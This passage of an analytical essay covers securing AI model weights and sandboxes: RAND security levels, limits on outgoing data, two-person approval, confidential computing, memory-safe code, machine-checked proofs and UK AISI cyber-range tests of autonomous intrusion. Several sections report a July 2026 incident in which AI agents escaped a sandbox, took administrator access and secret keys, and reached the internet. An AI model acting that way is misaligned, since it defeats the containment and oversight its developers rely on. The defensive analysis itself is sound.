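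| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the last two. Some said SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

RAND asks for more layers at higher security levels because it assumes that attackers will have zero-days. An audit helps most when a thief has to get through several layers, as with the Pwn2Own attacks that needed several flaws at once. An audit does nothing to stop an employee whose job allows them through every layer.

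RAND also wants companies to shrink the attack surface. At SL3, the code that handles the weights should be small and offer only simple forms of access. At SL4, the part that matters for security should be small enough for people to review comprehensively, often by hand. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". This advice fits the earlier calculation, in which faster search helped a small system far more than a large one.

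In 2024, RAND listed proactive searches for zero-days only under SL5, its highest security level. AI has since made these searches much cheaper. OpenAI, for example, used it to find 948 flaws in the Linux kernel for about $1.2 million. A company can now adopt this SL5 measure long before it has an isolated network or eight layers of security.

### Sorting the attack routes

RAND's catalogue has 38 attack routes in nine categories. Most of the routes have precedents in real attacks. RAND did not sort them by whether an audit would help, but we can do so roughly if we assume the audit covers settings as well as code.

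| Effect of an audit | Attack routes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Could close | Undiscovered flaws in ordinary software, in login and encryption systems, and in the software that runs models | 6 |
| Could narrow | Known flaws without an installed fix, wrong settings, forgotten copies of the weights, weaker ways to log in, excessive permissions, planted backdoors, compromised suppliers | 10 |
| Leaves open | Stolen or guessed credentials, bribery, blackmail, planted employees, break-ins, eavesdropping, imitation of a model from its answers | 22 |

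These counts do not measure risk, because each route counts once, whether it is a military takeover of a data center or a zero-day in widely used software, which is far more common. RAND considers eight of the routes feasible only for attackers at the level of state hacking groups.

How well an AI auditor can find the routes in the middle row depends on what it can see. It can compare a server's settings with the company's rules, but it may not know about a copy of the weights that a researcher made for an experiment two years ago. It can read a supplier's source code if the supplier shares it, but someone who plants a backdoor there will try to make it look harmless.

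RAND warns that strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. Suppose a thief could get in through a software flaw, a stolen login or a bribed employee, and each has an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 27%, and removing every software flaw lowers it only to 19%.

The thief may also put the saved effort into the other two. Pesoli and colleagues point out that attackers already switch between methods according to cost, and that going through credentials, insiders or suppliers can be cheaper than developing a new exploit. They therefore do not expect cheaper bug finding to increase attackers' abilities in proportion.

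### How intrusions begin at ordinary companies

Verizon's annual report (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, making flaws the most common starting point for the first time in the report's 19 years. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, that share rose from 20% a year earlier, while the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%. Security Point Break (2026) notes that part of this fall comes from a change in Verizon's categories.

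*M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers intrusions that Mandiant, Google's security company, investigated in 2025. It gives separate figures for cloud systems, where AI companies often keep weights.

| How the intruder first got in | All investigations | Cloud systems |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 32% | 6% |
| Deception by phone | 11% | 23% |
| Access gained by an earlier intruder | 10% | not listed |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
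| Deception by email | 6% | 15% |
| Insider | 6% | 14% |
| Another company's compromised system | 5% | 17% |
| Other | 21% | 9% |

The shares cover only intrusions whose first step Mandiant could identify. By these figures, a perfect audit would have prevented at most about a third of all the intrusions and about one in seventeen of those in cloud systems, assuming the intruders did not find another way in.

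The true share is lower for audits that look for unknown flaws, because attackers often use flaws that already have fixes. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organizations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to fix one fully rose from 32 to 43 days. Unknown flaws still matter a great deal, though. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were all zero-days at first. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that exploitation began, on average, about seven days before the fix came out.

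An intrusion also involves more than the first step. Mandiant describes a Chinese espionage group that hid on network equipment, probably captured valid logins there, and used them to copy virtual machines, including some that stored passwords. An audit of the software holding the passwords might have found no flaw, since the group had logged in as a legitimate user.

Ordinary companies are an imperfect guide to AI developers. Many of their attackers want money quickly and choose the easiest victim to reach. A state that wants one particular model can spend years on one target, and may have zero-days that no ordinary criminal could afford. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so statistics from known cases probably underrepresent the most sophisticated methods. On the other hand, AI companies may patch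 faster and check their staff more carefully than a typical company. Both reports cover 2025 or earlier, before the strongest bug-hunting models existed, so the share of intrusions that begin with a software flaw may have changed.

Most of the insiders in Mandiant's cases were North Koreans who had obtained technical jobs under false pretenses. Mandiant also found criminals bribing employees and contractors for their logins. RAND had listed both methods as ways to steal weights. The North Korean workers usually wanted a salary, but a state could place someone in an AI company to steal weights.

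### Limits on outgoing data

Some defenses work no matter how the thief got in, so they also protect against undiscovered flaws. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed responses to AI bug hunting. They found the best evidence for established secure design practices and the fewest measurements for defenses that rely on language models.

One such defense makes use of the weights' size. A password fits in a text message, but the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If a company limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold them, the time needed to copy the weights is

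time = size of the weights / permitted rate

In an invented example, an attacker copies one terabyte of weights at one megabyte a second, which takes about 11.6 days. The company can use this time to notice the unusual traffic and stop it. Ten terabytes would take about 116 days at the same rate.

Whether 11.6 days is enough depends on how quickly the company notices the theft. In Mandiant's investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. A thief who started copying on the first day would finish before the 14-day median. To make the copying take 122 days, the company would have to lower the limit to about 95 kilobytes a second. However, a steady flow of data out of a protected network is a warning sign, so the company could detect the theft faster than a typical intrusion.

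In the July 2026 escape from OpenAI's sandbox, agents had internet access for 11 days before an alert ended the tests. That would have been enough time to send out 950 gigabytes at one megabyte a second, though the agents were looking for answers to their test, not weights.

The limit must also be high enough to serve the company's customers. Suppose a service produces five million tokens (pieces of words) a second, at about four bytes each. That is 20 megabytes a second, a rate at which an intruder could copy a terabyte in 14 hours. If the company spreads the work over 1,000 servers and limits each to 20 kilobytes a second, an intruder who controls one server would need about 19 months. One who controls all of them would still need only 14 hours. The measure therefore works best when an intruder cannot easily move from one server to the next.

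This trade-off may explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. A company that serves text can set a much lower limit than one that serves video.

RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit on network traffic at SL4, because an intruder who controls a machine may be able to switch off a limit set in software. Even a limit enforced by hardware doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. It also does little against a rival who trains a new model on the existing model's answers, since those answers leave through the normal service.

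### Approval by two people

A company can also require two people to approve access to the weights. A thief who steals one employee's login or bribes one employee would still need a second employee's approval.

As an invented example, suppose 200 employees can access the weights, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of turning against the company or losing control of their account.

| Employees with access | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are compromised |
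|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Requiring a second approval lowers the yearly risk about tenfold, and so does cutting the number of employees with access by 90%. Doing both lowers it about a thousandfold, because the number of possible pairs of employees shrinks much faster than the number of employees.

The calculation assumes that compromises are independent, which understates the risk. A thief can target two people, and someone who takes over the company's login system may be able to impersonate both. A busy colleague may also approve a request without reading it.

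Rules that require two employees to approve access to the weights mainly cover access by people, because inference servers load weights many times a day and no company could have two employees approve each load. An intruder who controls such a server may never need approval, so the rules work better against insiders than against flaws in the server. The software that checks the approvals can also have flaws, but it can be quite small, which makes it a good candidate for a thorough audit.

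### Confidential computing

Encryption on disk stops protecting weights once a server loads them. Confidential computing uses hardware to also protect them in memory. The processor sets aside an area of memory and either encrypts its contents or blocks the rest of the machine from reading them. Before any weights arrive, the hardware produces a signed statement of which software is running in the protected area. The key management system checks this statement and releases the decryption key only if the software is an approved version. The server then decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

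An administrator of the machine, or an intruder who has taken over its operating system, should then be unable to read the weights. This would make some flaws shown at Pwn2Own much less harmful, such as those in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that gave attackers control of the host. This protection would not help against an attacker who takes over the inference server, because that program runs inside the protected area. The signed statement shows that the server is running the approved version, but that version can still have undiscovered flaws.

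The hardware can have flaws as well. Academic researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in confidential computing, and in 2025 several teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat protections in leading chip makers' products. Chip makers generally do not promise to stop such attacks, so guards and locked cages remain necessary. Hardware flaws are also harder to eliminate than software flaws, because fixing one may require replacing the chips.

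RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, RAND judged it feasible in the near term but not ready for everyday use. Two years later, a presentation by Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, reported advances in confidential computing on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPU and NVIDIA's chips, the main hardware Anthropic uses to run its models. Clinton (2026) also wrote in *The Permanent Defender Advantage has a Single Point of Failure* that every company in the industry now agreed that the technology was part of the solution. We can't infer from this agreement how much of any company's computing the technology already protects.

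### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic announced stronger protection for its weights, under a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It adopted the standard before establishing that the model required it. Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a rule that employees' computers run only approved programs.

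Anthropic also described "preliminary" limits on outgoing data, which it expects to lower until a thief would struggle to copy the weights unnoticed even after breaking into much of the company's network. To set the limits, the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which it says also improved its ability to detect intrusions.

Anthropic designed these controls mainly against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. It said it still had to improve its protection against more sophisticated insiders. That suggests protection close to RAND's SL3 but short of it, since SL3 includes insiders. Anthropic did not claim it could stop a determined government. It may also turn the measures off if it finds that a model does not need them.

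OpenAI made a broader promise after the July 2026 incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is tightening access to model weights and building more isolated sandboxes. OpenAI gives much less detail about weights than Anthropic did, so outsiders can't easily compare the promise with RAND's levels.

The incident also showed that an AI agent can become a kind of insider. By July 19, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters and had reached secret keys for its cloud services. RAND's insider measures could help against agents too. An agent with one stolen login would still need a second person's approval, and a limit on outgoing data applies to agents as well as employees.

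Neither company's statement amounts to SL5. In 2024, RAND called that level "currently not possible" and doubted that any internet-connected system using the security products then on sale could withstand an attack by a determined and capable state. The main difficulty is that customers reach a commercial model over the internet, while SL5 calls for storing the weights on an isolated network. RAND recommended developing specialized devices that hold the weights and perform only the operations a model needs. It expected that companies would need help from national security agencies and that some of the work would take years.

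In a follow-up study, RAND examined algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build and train a model. It listed 44 attack routes and found this knowledge harder to protect than weights because it is spread among many people. An engineer can carry an insight out of the building by remembering it, and limits on outgoing data would not prevent that. RAND also said that most leading developers may already follow many of the practices required at the lower security levels.

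### Clinton's single point of failure

In the abstract of a June 2026 keynote, Clinton (2026) predicted that software would stop shipping with security flaws within two to five years, because developers would have a model like Claude Mythos check every change before release. Clinton expected critical infrastructure to take longer. The prediction rests on Clinton's reasoning that software can be wrong in only a limited number of ways that are useful to an attacker.

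Clinton called the weights of the model that does the checking a "single point of failure". If they leaked, Clinton argued, the advantage would pass from defenders to attackers overnight. Anthropic should therefore protect the weights while giving as many defenders as possible access to the model. Defenders who could not rely on that access would turn to models with public weights.

I think "overnight" overstates the danger for a model that has been in use for some time. If defenders had already fixed the flaws the model could find, a thief running the same model would gain little. The harm from a leak therefore depends on how many of those flaws remain unfixed. By early November 2026, outside maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, so a thief with the model could have rediscovered many of the other 88%.

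The release of a comparable model with public weights is a partial test of what a leak would do. In June, Clinton warned that models with public weights could gain advanced hacking abilities within 7 to 10 months, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026). About two months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which gave attackers something close to a leaked Mythos, at least for attacks on a browser component. Lbath and colleagues found that the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks had not noticeably changed by autumn. A few months may be too short for the effect to appear, and public records would not include secret attacks.

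A leak would be more dangerous if the stolen model were far ahead of every public one, because defenders outside the company would have had little time to use it. AI companies often keep such models to themselves for months before release, so the weights need the strongest protection during that period.

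## Memory-safe code and machine-checked proofs as ways to prevent new flaws

Clinton expects developers to stop shipping flaws because an AI model will check every change. Developers can also introduce fewer flaws without relying on a model to notice each mistake. They can write in safer programming languages, prove that their code behaves as intended, or remove code that a system does not need.

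### Fixing one flaw or a whole kind

Gaynor's *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* (July 2026) argues that a team facing many flaws found by AI cannot succeed by fixing each one separately, because it will either fall behind or have no time for other work. Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, recommends changes that prevent a whole kind of flaw at once.

In one old web application with a few hundred thousand lines of code, every database query could let text from a user run as a command. The developers wrote one function that handled queries safely, then moved every query to it instead of reviewing each one. They also added an automatic check that rejected any other way of querying the database. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two, and the check kept developers from reintroducing them.

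Gaynor thinks the point of searching finished code is to learn where a project's tools let mistakes through, and that a team wastes this information if it fixes only the individual flaws and not the tools that allowed them. By Gaynor's count, six of the ten leading causes of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in 2025, including the top three, are suitable for such systemic fixes. Gaynor admits that some flaws do not fit this approach, and that working on systemic fixes can delay individual ones.

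Searching for flaws before release can also reduce the rate at which new ones enter released software. Schneier imagines AI tools that find and fix flaws during ordinary development, much as Sashiko already reviews patches for the Linux kernel.

Checks before release and design changes stop different flaws. In the hypothetical system with 10 easy and 2 subtle new flaws a year, the number of remaining flaws settled at 45, of which 5 were easy and 40 subtle. A check before release that caught every easy flaw but no subtle one would lower the total only to 40. A design change that prevented half of the new flaws of each type would lower it to 22.5, even if no searcher could recognize the subtle flaws.

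### Android's move to safer languages

Memory-safe languages are another systemic fix. In C and C++, programmers decide how much memory to reserve for data and when to release it. A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the reserved space, or keeps using memory after releasing it. Attackers can sometimes use such an error to take control of the program. Java and Kotlin manage memory automatically. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects most code that could make these errors.

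Google decided to write new code for its Android operating system in memory-safe languages and leave the old code in place. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 responses to AI bug hunting and found strong evidence only for this approach.

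*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust. Google's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million lines, which is 5,000 times the Rust rate. One flaw is a small sample, but even at the top of the 95% confidence range for Rust, the C and C++ rate would be about 900 times as high. The Rust code is also newer, so searchers have had less time to examine it. If they had found only a third of its flaws, the C and C++ rate would still be at least 300 times as high.

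The one flaw was in a section marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler cannot check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such sections. Google fixed the flaw before any public release, and a protection in Android's memory system would have kept attackers from exploiting it anyway.

At Google, changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than those in C++, and developers undid medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often. These figures partly undercut the objection that teams are too busy for systemic fixes, although they do not include the time it takes to learn a new language.

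Memory-safe languages do not prevent other kinds of mistakes. None of the 43 flaws in Artifactory that JFrog published in the summer of 2026 was a memory error, so using such a language would not have prevented any of them.

### The old code that remains

Google's policy leaves much old C and C++ running, so it works well only if that code gets safer over time. This happens if people have already found most of the flaws in old code, leaving the rest concentrated in new code. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average flaw in open-source projects survives four years. At that rate, if developers stopped adding memory errors completely, yearly reports of them would fall by 71% in five years. Android's fell by at least 78%, even though its developers were still adding some C++.

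The old flaws that AI found in 2026 make this less reassuring. Android's figures end in 2025, before the strongest bug-hunting models appeared, and they count only flaws that someone found, so many subtle flaws may remain. But the share of old flaws among the records that researchers could date rose only slightly in 2026, so new code may still have more flaws per line than old code.

Preventing new flaws also makes searching old code more worthwhile. If the invented system with 60 flaws gained no new ones, the tenfold search would leave an average of 0.15 flaws after three years, with an 86% chance that none remained. With 12 new flaws a year, that chance never rises above 0.25%. Subtle flaws would still take much longer to find. At a yearly search rate of 0.05, about 24 of 40 would remain after ten years.

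Developers could instead translate the old code. Lbath and colleagues consider this an open problem, because the published AI translations from C to safe Rust cover programs of a few thousand lines at most. The Linux kernel has 43 million lines. Developers can add Rust to it gradually, and Android's version of the kernel now includes a Rust driver. But a sandbox that runs on Linux will depend mostly on C for years.

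### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A machine-checked proof shows that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, whereas a test shows only that the program worked on the inputs someone tried. Someone first writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of the property, such as that the program never writes outside its reserved memory. They then write a proof, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. The checker rejects invalid proofs, so a mistake in writing one wastes time but doesn't get a false proof accepted. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs an excellent task for AI models.

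Unlike a clean audit, a proof can rule out flaws that no person or AI would have noticed, provided that they violate the specification.

A machine-checked proof still relies on assumptions. The specification has to describe what people actually want, and the mathematical model of the processor and operating system has to match the real ones. The proof checker has to work correctly. If the proof is about source code, the compiler has to translate it correctly.

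Proofs used to take too much work for most software. One of the best-known examples of verified software is the seL4 microkernel, a very small kernel that does little more than isolate programs and let them communicate. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, verifying the Linux kernel would take about 100,000 person-years.

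seL4 is encouraging for AI sandboxes because it shows that the code that isolates programs can be small enough to prove correct. A developer could run Linux in a virtual machine on top of a verified layer, so that an agent that took over Linux would still be confined. astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists hypervisors among the software worth verifying for this reason. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs for encryption software, which weight storage depends on but which does not confine an agent.

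### Proofs for 123 libraries

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes work with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The work began with existing fuzz tests, each written for one entry point (a place where a program can call the library). An automatic process turned the tests into specifications. Claude then proved that, for 239 entry points, the program would always finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes. A fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

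OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines. Either amount is too much for anyone to read, but only the proof checker needs to process the proofs.

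Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a vulnerability in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Attempting a proof can therefore help find flaws as well as rule them out.

The proofs have several limits that matter for AI systems. They cover only the code that the tests can reach, which may be just part of a library. An inference server could enforce the 64-megabyte limit on ordinary requests by refusing larger ones, but files of model weights are far bigger. The proofs also assume a RISC-V processor, while most AI servers use other designs. Work is under way on x86, the design used in most ordinary servers, and *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on it.

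The more basic limit is that a program can be insecure without crashing. For example, a server can give a file to the wrong person and finish normally. A proof can rule this out only if its specification defines who may read which file. Claude did go further with one part of the Linux kernel, proving that its code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. No such standard exists for what an AI sandbox should allow, so its developer would have to write the specification.

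### Where verified systems fail

Mistakes may remain in the parts of a system that its proofs do not cover. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study of verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. In it, Fonseca and others found that these systems failed mostly at their interfaces with unverified code.

Later cases fit this pattern. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reviews nine years of HACL*, a verified encryption library. Its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C code that connects the library to different kinds of computers. In 2026, a fuzzer testing a verified compression program found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, as kirancodes describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

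Developers can tell a proof checker to accept a step temporarily without checking it. Symbolic Software (2026) reported that the specification for an encryption method in another Cryspen library had described the wrong function since August 2024. The developers had told the checker to accept the proof that the code matched this specification, yet the project's status page listed that part as verified. An AI company should therefore check which steps were accepted without proof before relying on the result.

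A flaw can also come from software that a proof assumes to be correct. In November 2026, the *Release Notes* (2026) for OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to other computers, announced a workaround for a critical flaw that could let someone bypass the password check on some Linux systems. OpenSSH is not a verified system, but its developers traced the cause to something outside their server program, so a proof about that program alone could have missed it.

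Proofs are still useful despite these failures. In HACL*, the remaining flaws were in a much smaller amount of code, and auditors knew where to look. An AI company could prove the core of its sandbox correct and direct its AI audits at the specification and the unverified connections. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that deciding what to prove becomes the hard part as AI makes proofs easier to produce.

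In OpenAI's July incident, a verified hypervisor could have stopped the agents from taking over the machine beneath their sandbox, but not from reaching the internet through Artifactory.

### Putting less code within reach

Developers can also protect a system from unknown flaws by removing code or restricting who can reach it. Anthropic used Claude to look for code that outsiders could reach but didn't need to (Rohlf, 2026, *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*). Claude examined 25 open-source projects totaling more than five million lines and reported 493 issues.

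Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, reports that all eleven projects that require users to log in exposed some code before the login. Claude found 93 places where this exposure was unnecessary. It also found 162 risky combinations of settings that the software accepted without a warning, 94 of which turned off a security control. One combination, which had existed for 21 years, made a server accept any client when it was supposed to accept only those with a valid certificate. A search for memory errors would not find such a problem, and an operator could create it without changing any code.

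According to Lbath and colleagues, Anthropic removed a fifth of the OpenSSH code that someone can reach before logging in. The OpenSSH project has adopted at least one of Rohlf's suggestions. In release 10.5, the server checks whether it allows a type of key before it processes the key.

Removing a fifth of the reachable code helps only modestly by itself. If flaws are spread evenly, an average of 6 flaws falls to 4.8, and the chance that none is left rises from 0.25% to 0.8%. For the small system with an average of 0.5 flaws, that chance rises from 61% to 67%. Unlike an audit, removing code works equally well against easy and subtle flaws. Removing 50% to 85% of the attack surface, as in the kernel experiment mentioned earlier, would help much more.

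Reducing the code that can be reached without logging in does not help against someone who already has a login, as OpenAI's agents did when they took over Artifactory in June. For an AI sandbox, the important measure is how much code an agent can reach from inside it, with all the access its task requires.

### New flaws from AI-written code and fixes

AI may also add new flaws faster by producing more code. In April 2026, Schneier wrote that AI-written software was generally full of vulnerabilities, both because models write insecure code and because many of their users do not understand security. He gave no measured rate and thought that models were improving.

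The number of new flaws depends on the amount of code as well as its quality. If AI lets the owners of the invented system write twice as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the system gains 24 flaws a year instead of 12. To keep the stock of flaws at 6, they would have to double the search rate again or prevent half of the new flaws before release. If the AI-written code had half as many flaws per line as human code, the system would still gain 12 flaws a year.

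Programs written by the same model may also share mistakes. Running several versions of a program together should catch errors that only one of them makes. But in a test cited by Lbath and colleagues, three AI-written versions of the same software provided 43% of the improvement expected from independent versions. A company that used one model to write both its sandbox and a backup barrier could have the same flaw in both.

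Fixes written by AI can be faulty too. On a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84%. At that rate, unreviewed AI fixes for the 948 kernel flaws OpenAI found would leave about 150 to 180 open. Lbath and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which a model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities, and a report by the software company 1Password that AI fixes for complex new flaws were often defective.

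Review removes many of the bad fixes. In another test, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reader on about 85% of fixes. Suppose that 18 of 100 fixes are faulty and that the judge misjudges 15% of the good fixes and 15% of the faulty ones. It would accept about 72 fixes, with about 3 of them (4%) faulty. That is lower than the 7% of security fixes that failed to remove the vulnerability completely in a measurement from before AI wrote fixes. But the judge would also reject about 12 good fixes, which someone would have to recheck.

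Faulty fixes do less damage to depletion than they may seem to. If a share f of fixes each add one new flaw, and every discovered flaw gets a fix, the long-run number of discoveries per year is

discoveries = η / (1 − f)

If other causes add 12 new flaws a year and 5% of fixes add another, people would find about 12.6 a year, and the tenfold search would leave a stock of 6.3 flaws instead of 6. If 20% of fixes added a flaw, the stock would still be only 7.5. A fix that fails to remove the original flaw is a different danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw is and the owners may then stop looking for it.

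AI can also write safer code from the start. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would then prefer that code to handwritten code. In a similar project at Anthropic, Claude used Rust to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of the Python language. The interpreter was checked with a verification tool called Verus. AI agents often run Python code, so a developer could use a component like this inside a sandbox. The component would still need a specification of which files and connections the agent's code may use.

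## The UK AI Security Institute's hardened network and the problem of newer models

Safer languages, proofs and smaller programs take years to put in place. Meanwhile, AI companies keep producing models that are better at finding flaws, so a sandbox that contains one model may not contain its successor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured how large the difference between a model and its successor can be.

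### A network with no planned way in

AISI runs some of its tests on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. The designers deliberately left a weak route in its earlier ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, a small, weakly defended company network called The Last Ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the simulated attack has 32 steps and would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

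AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder range with no deliberate weak route. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and the security company SpecterOps worked on it for five months, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI told each model only its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

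The table combines the results from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) with the times and costs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
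| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is probably above 78%. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

AISI reports that both Astra models did original security research, something it had not seen in its ranges before. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. AISI says its results support that rating for both models. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol lower, at "High".

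### The conditions of the test

AISI switched off the safeguards that limit what OpenAI's models will do in public use, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could achieve. But the condition is realistic for containment, because OpenAI had also turned off some of its safeguards for the test from which its agents escaped in July.

The network had automatic protections, but no security team watched for alarms or responded to them. The test therefore can't show whether a security team would have noticed the models.

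A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, even though AISI had planned the network carefully and had experts review its design. The models still had no login, but according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), they effectively began as an intruder who already had a foothold.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits of the test. The machines lacked updates released since September 2026, so some of the weaknesses may have had fixes by November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer possible ways in but also less to search.

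Because of these conditions, the success rates are a poor guide to how a fully updated network with active defenders would fare. The comparison between the models is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though the missing updates and extra access should have helped it too.

### How a clean audit goes out of date

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026. The owner of a network like Zero Energy who tested it with Sol that month would have been reassured. By mid-November OpenAI had two models that could break in every time, although nobody had made the network less secure.

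Sol's failures were also weaker evidence than they seemed. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions. Even without these changes, a model with a 5% chance of success per run would fail twelve times in a row 54% of the time.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports a similar jump. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. If the owners of those systems had fixed every problem that Sol solved, GPT-6 Astra could still have solved at least 52. In OpenAI's searches of the Linux kernel, Sol also found less than a fifth as many flaws as the later GPT-6 Cyber.

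A model can also improve while keeping the same name. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference could be due to chance, but the newer version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done. An audit with one version of a model may therefore be poor evidence of what a later version can do.

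The earlier example of a system with easy and subtle flaws shows how this can happen. The older search left 5 easy flaws and 40 subtle ones in the long run. Suppose a new model finds subtle flaws as quickly as the old one found easy ones. The system now has 45 flaws within the new model's reach instead of 5, even though its code hasn't changed. But the owners can search with the same model, which would leave about 6 of the subtle flaws after a year and eventually about 1.

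Nobody knows how many times this will happen. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin says it is reasonable to expect either that defenders will soon find most flaws or that each generation of models will keep finding more elaborate ones. He guesses that AI has already found most of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed, which fits the first view, but the kernel results so far fit the second.

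Chauvin also distinguishes finding software flaws from breaking into a live network. He expects finding flaws to favor defenders eventually, but thinks AI intrusions may remain a serious problem for a long time. Zero Energy tested intrusion, which can exploit weak settings and connections between machines as well as software flaws. A company could therefore have few software flaws left and still have a network that the next model can break into.

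### Why the developer could still stay ahead

An AI developer has its new model before anyone else does and decides when agents based on it get wide access. Before then, it can use the model to search its own sandboxes and weight storage for bugs. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI released the model the following week, so a useful test can fit into the days before a release. Twelve runs at the median cost come to about $2,000.

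The developer also has the source code and settings, while an outsider may have to infer them. This may partly explain why code owners seem to have gained the most from AI searches so far. Lbath and colleagues advise organizations with early access to restricted models to search their most exposed code first.

For two weeks, AISI staff used several advanced models to search a test copy of the institute's own research platform for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several real problems. One of these, in the institute's cloud systems, would have let an attacker impersonate other users, and an audit of source code alone could have missed it.

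Searching repeatedly gives the developer a further advantage, which we can estimate if the audit and the confined agents use the same model. Let p be the chance that one attempt finds a particular flaw. If the developer makes A attempts in an audit, and the agents later make B attempts to get out, the chance that the audit misses the flaw and an agent then finds it is

(1 − p)^A × [1 − (1 − p)^B]

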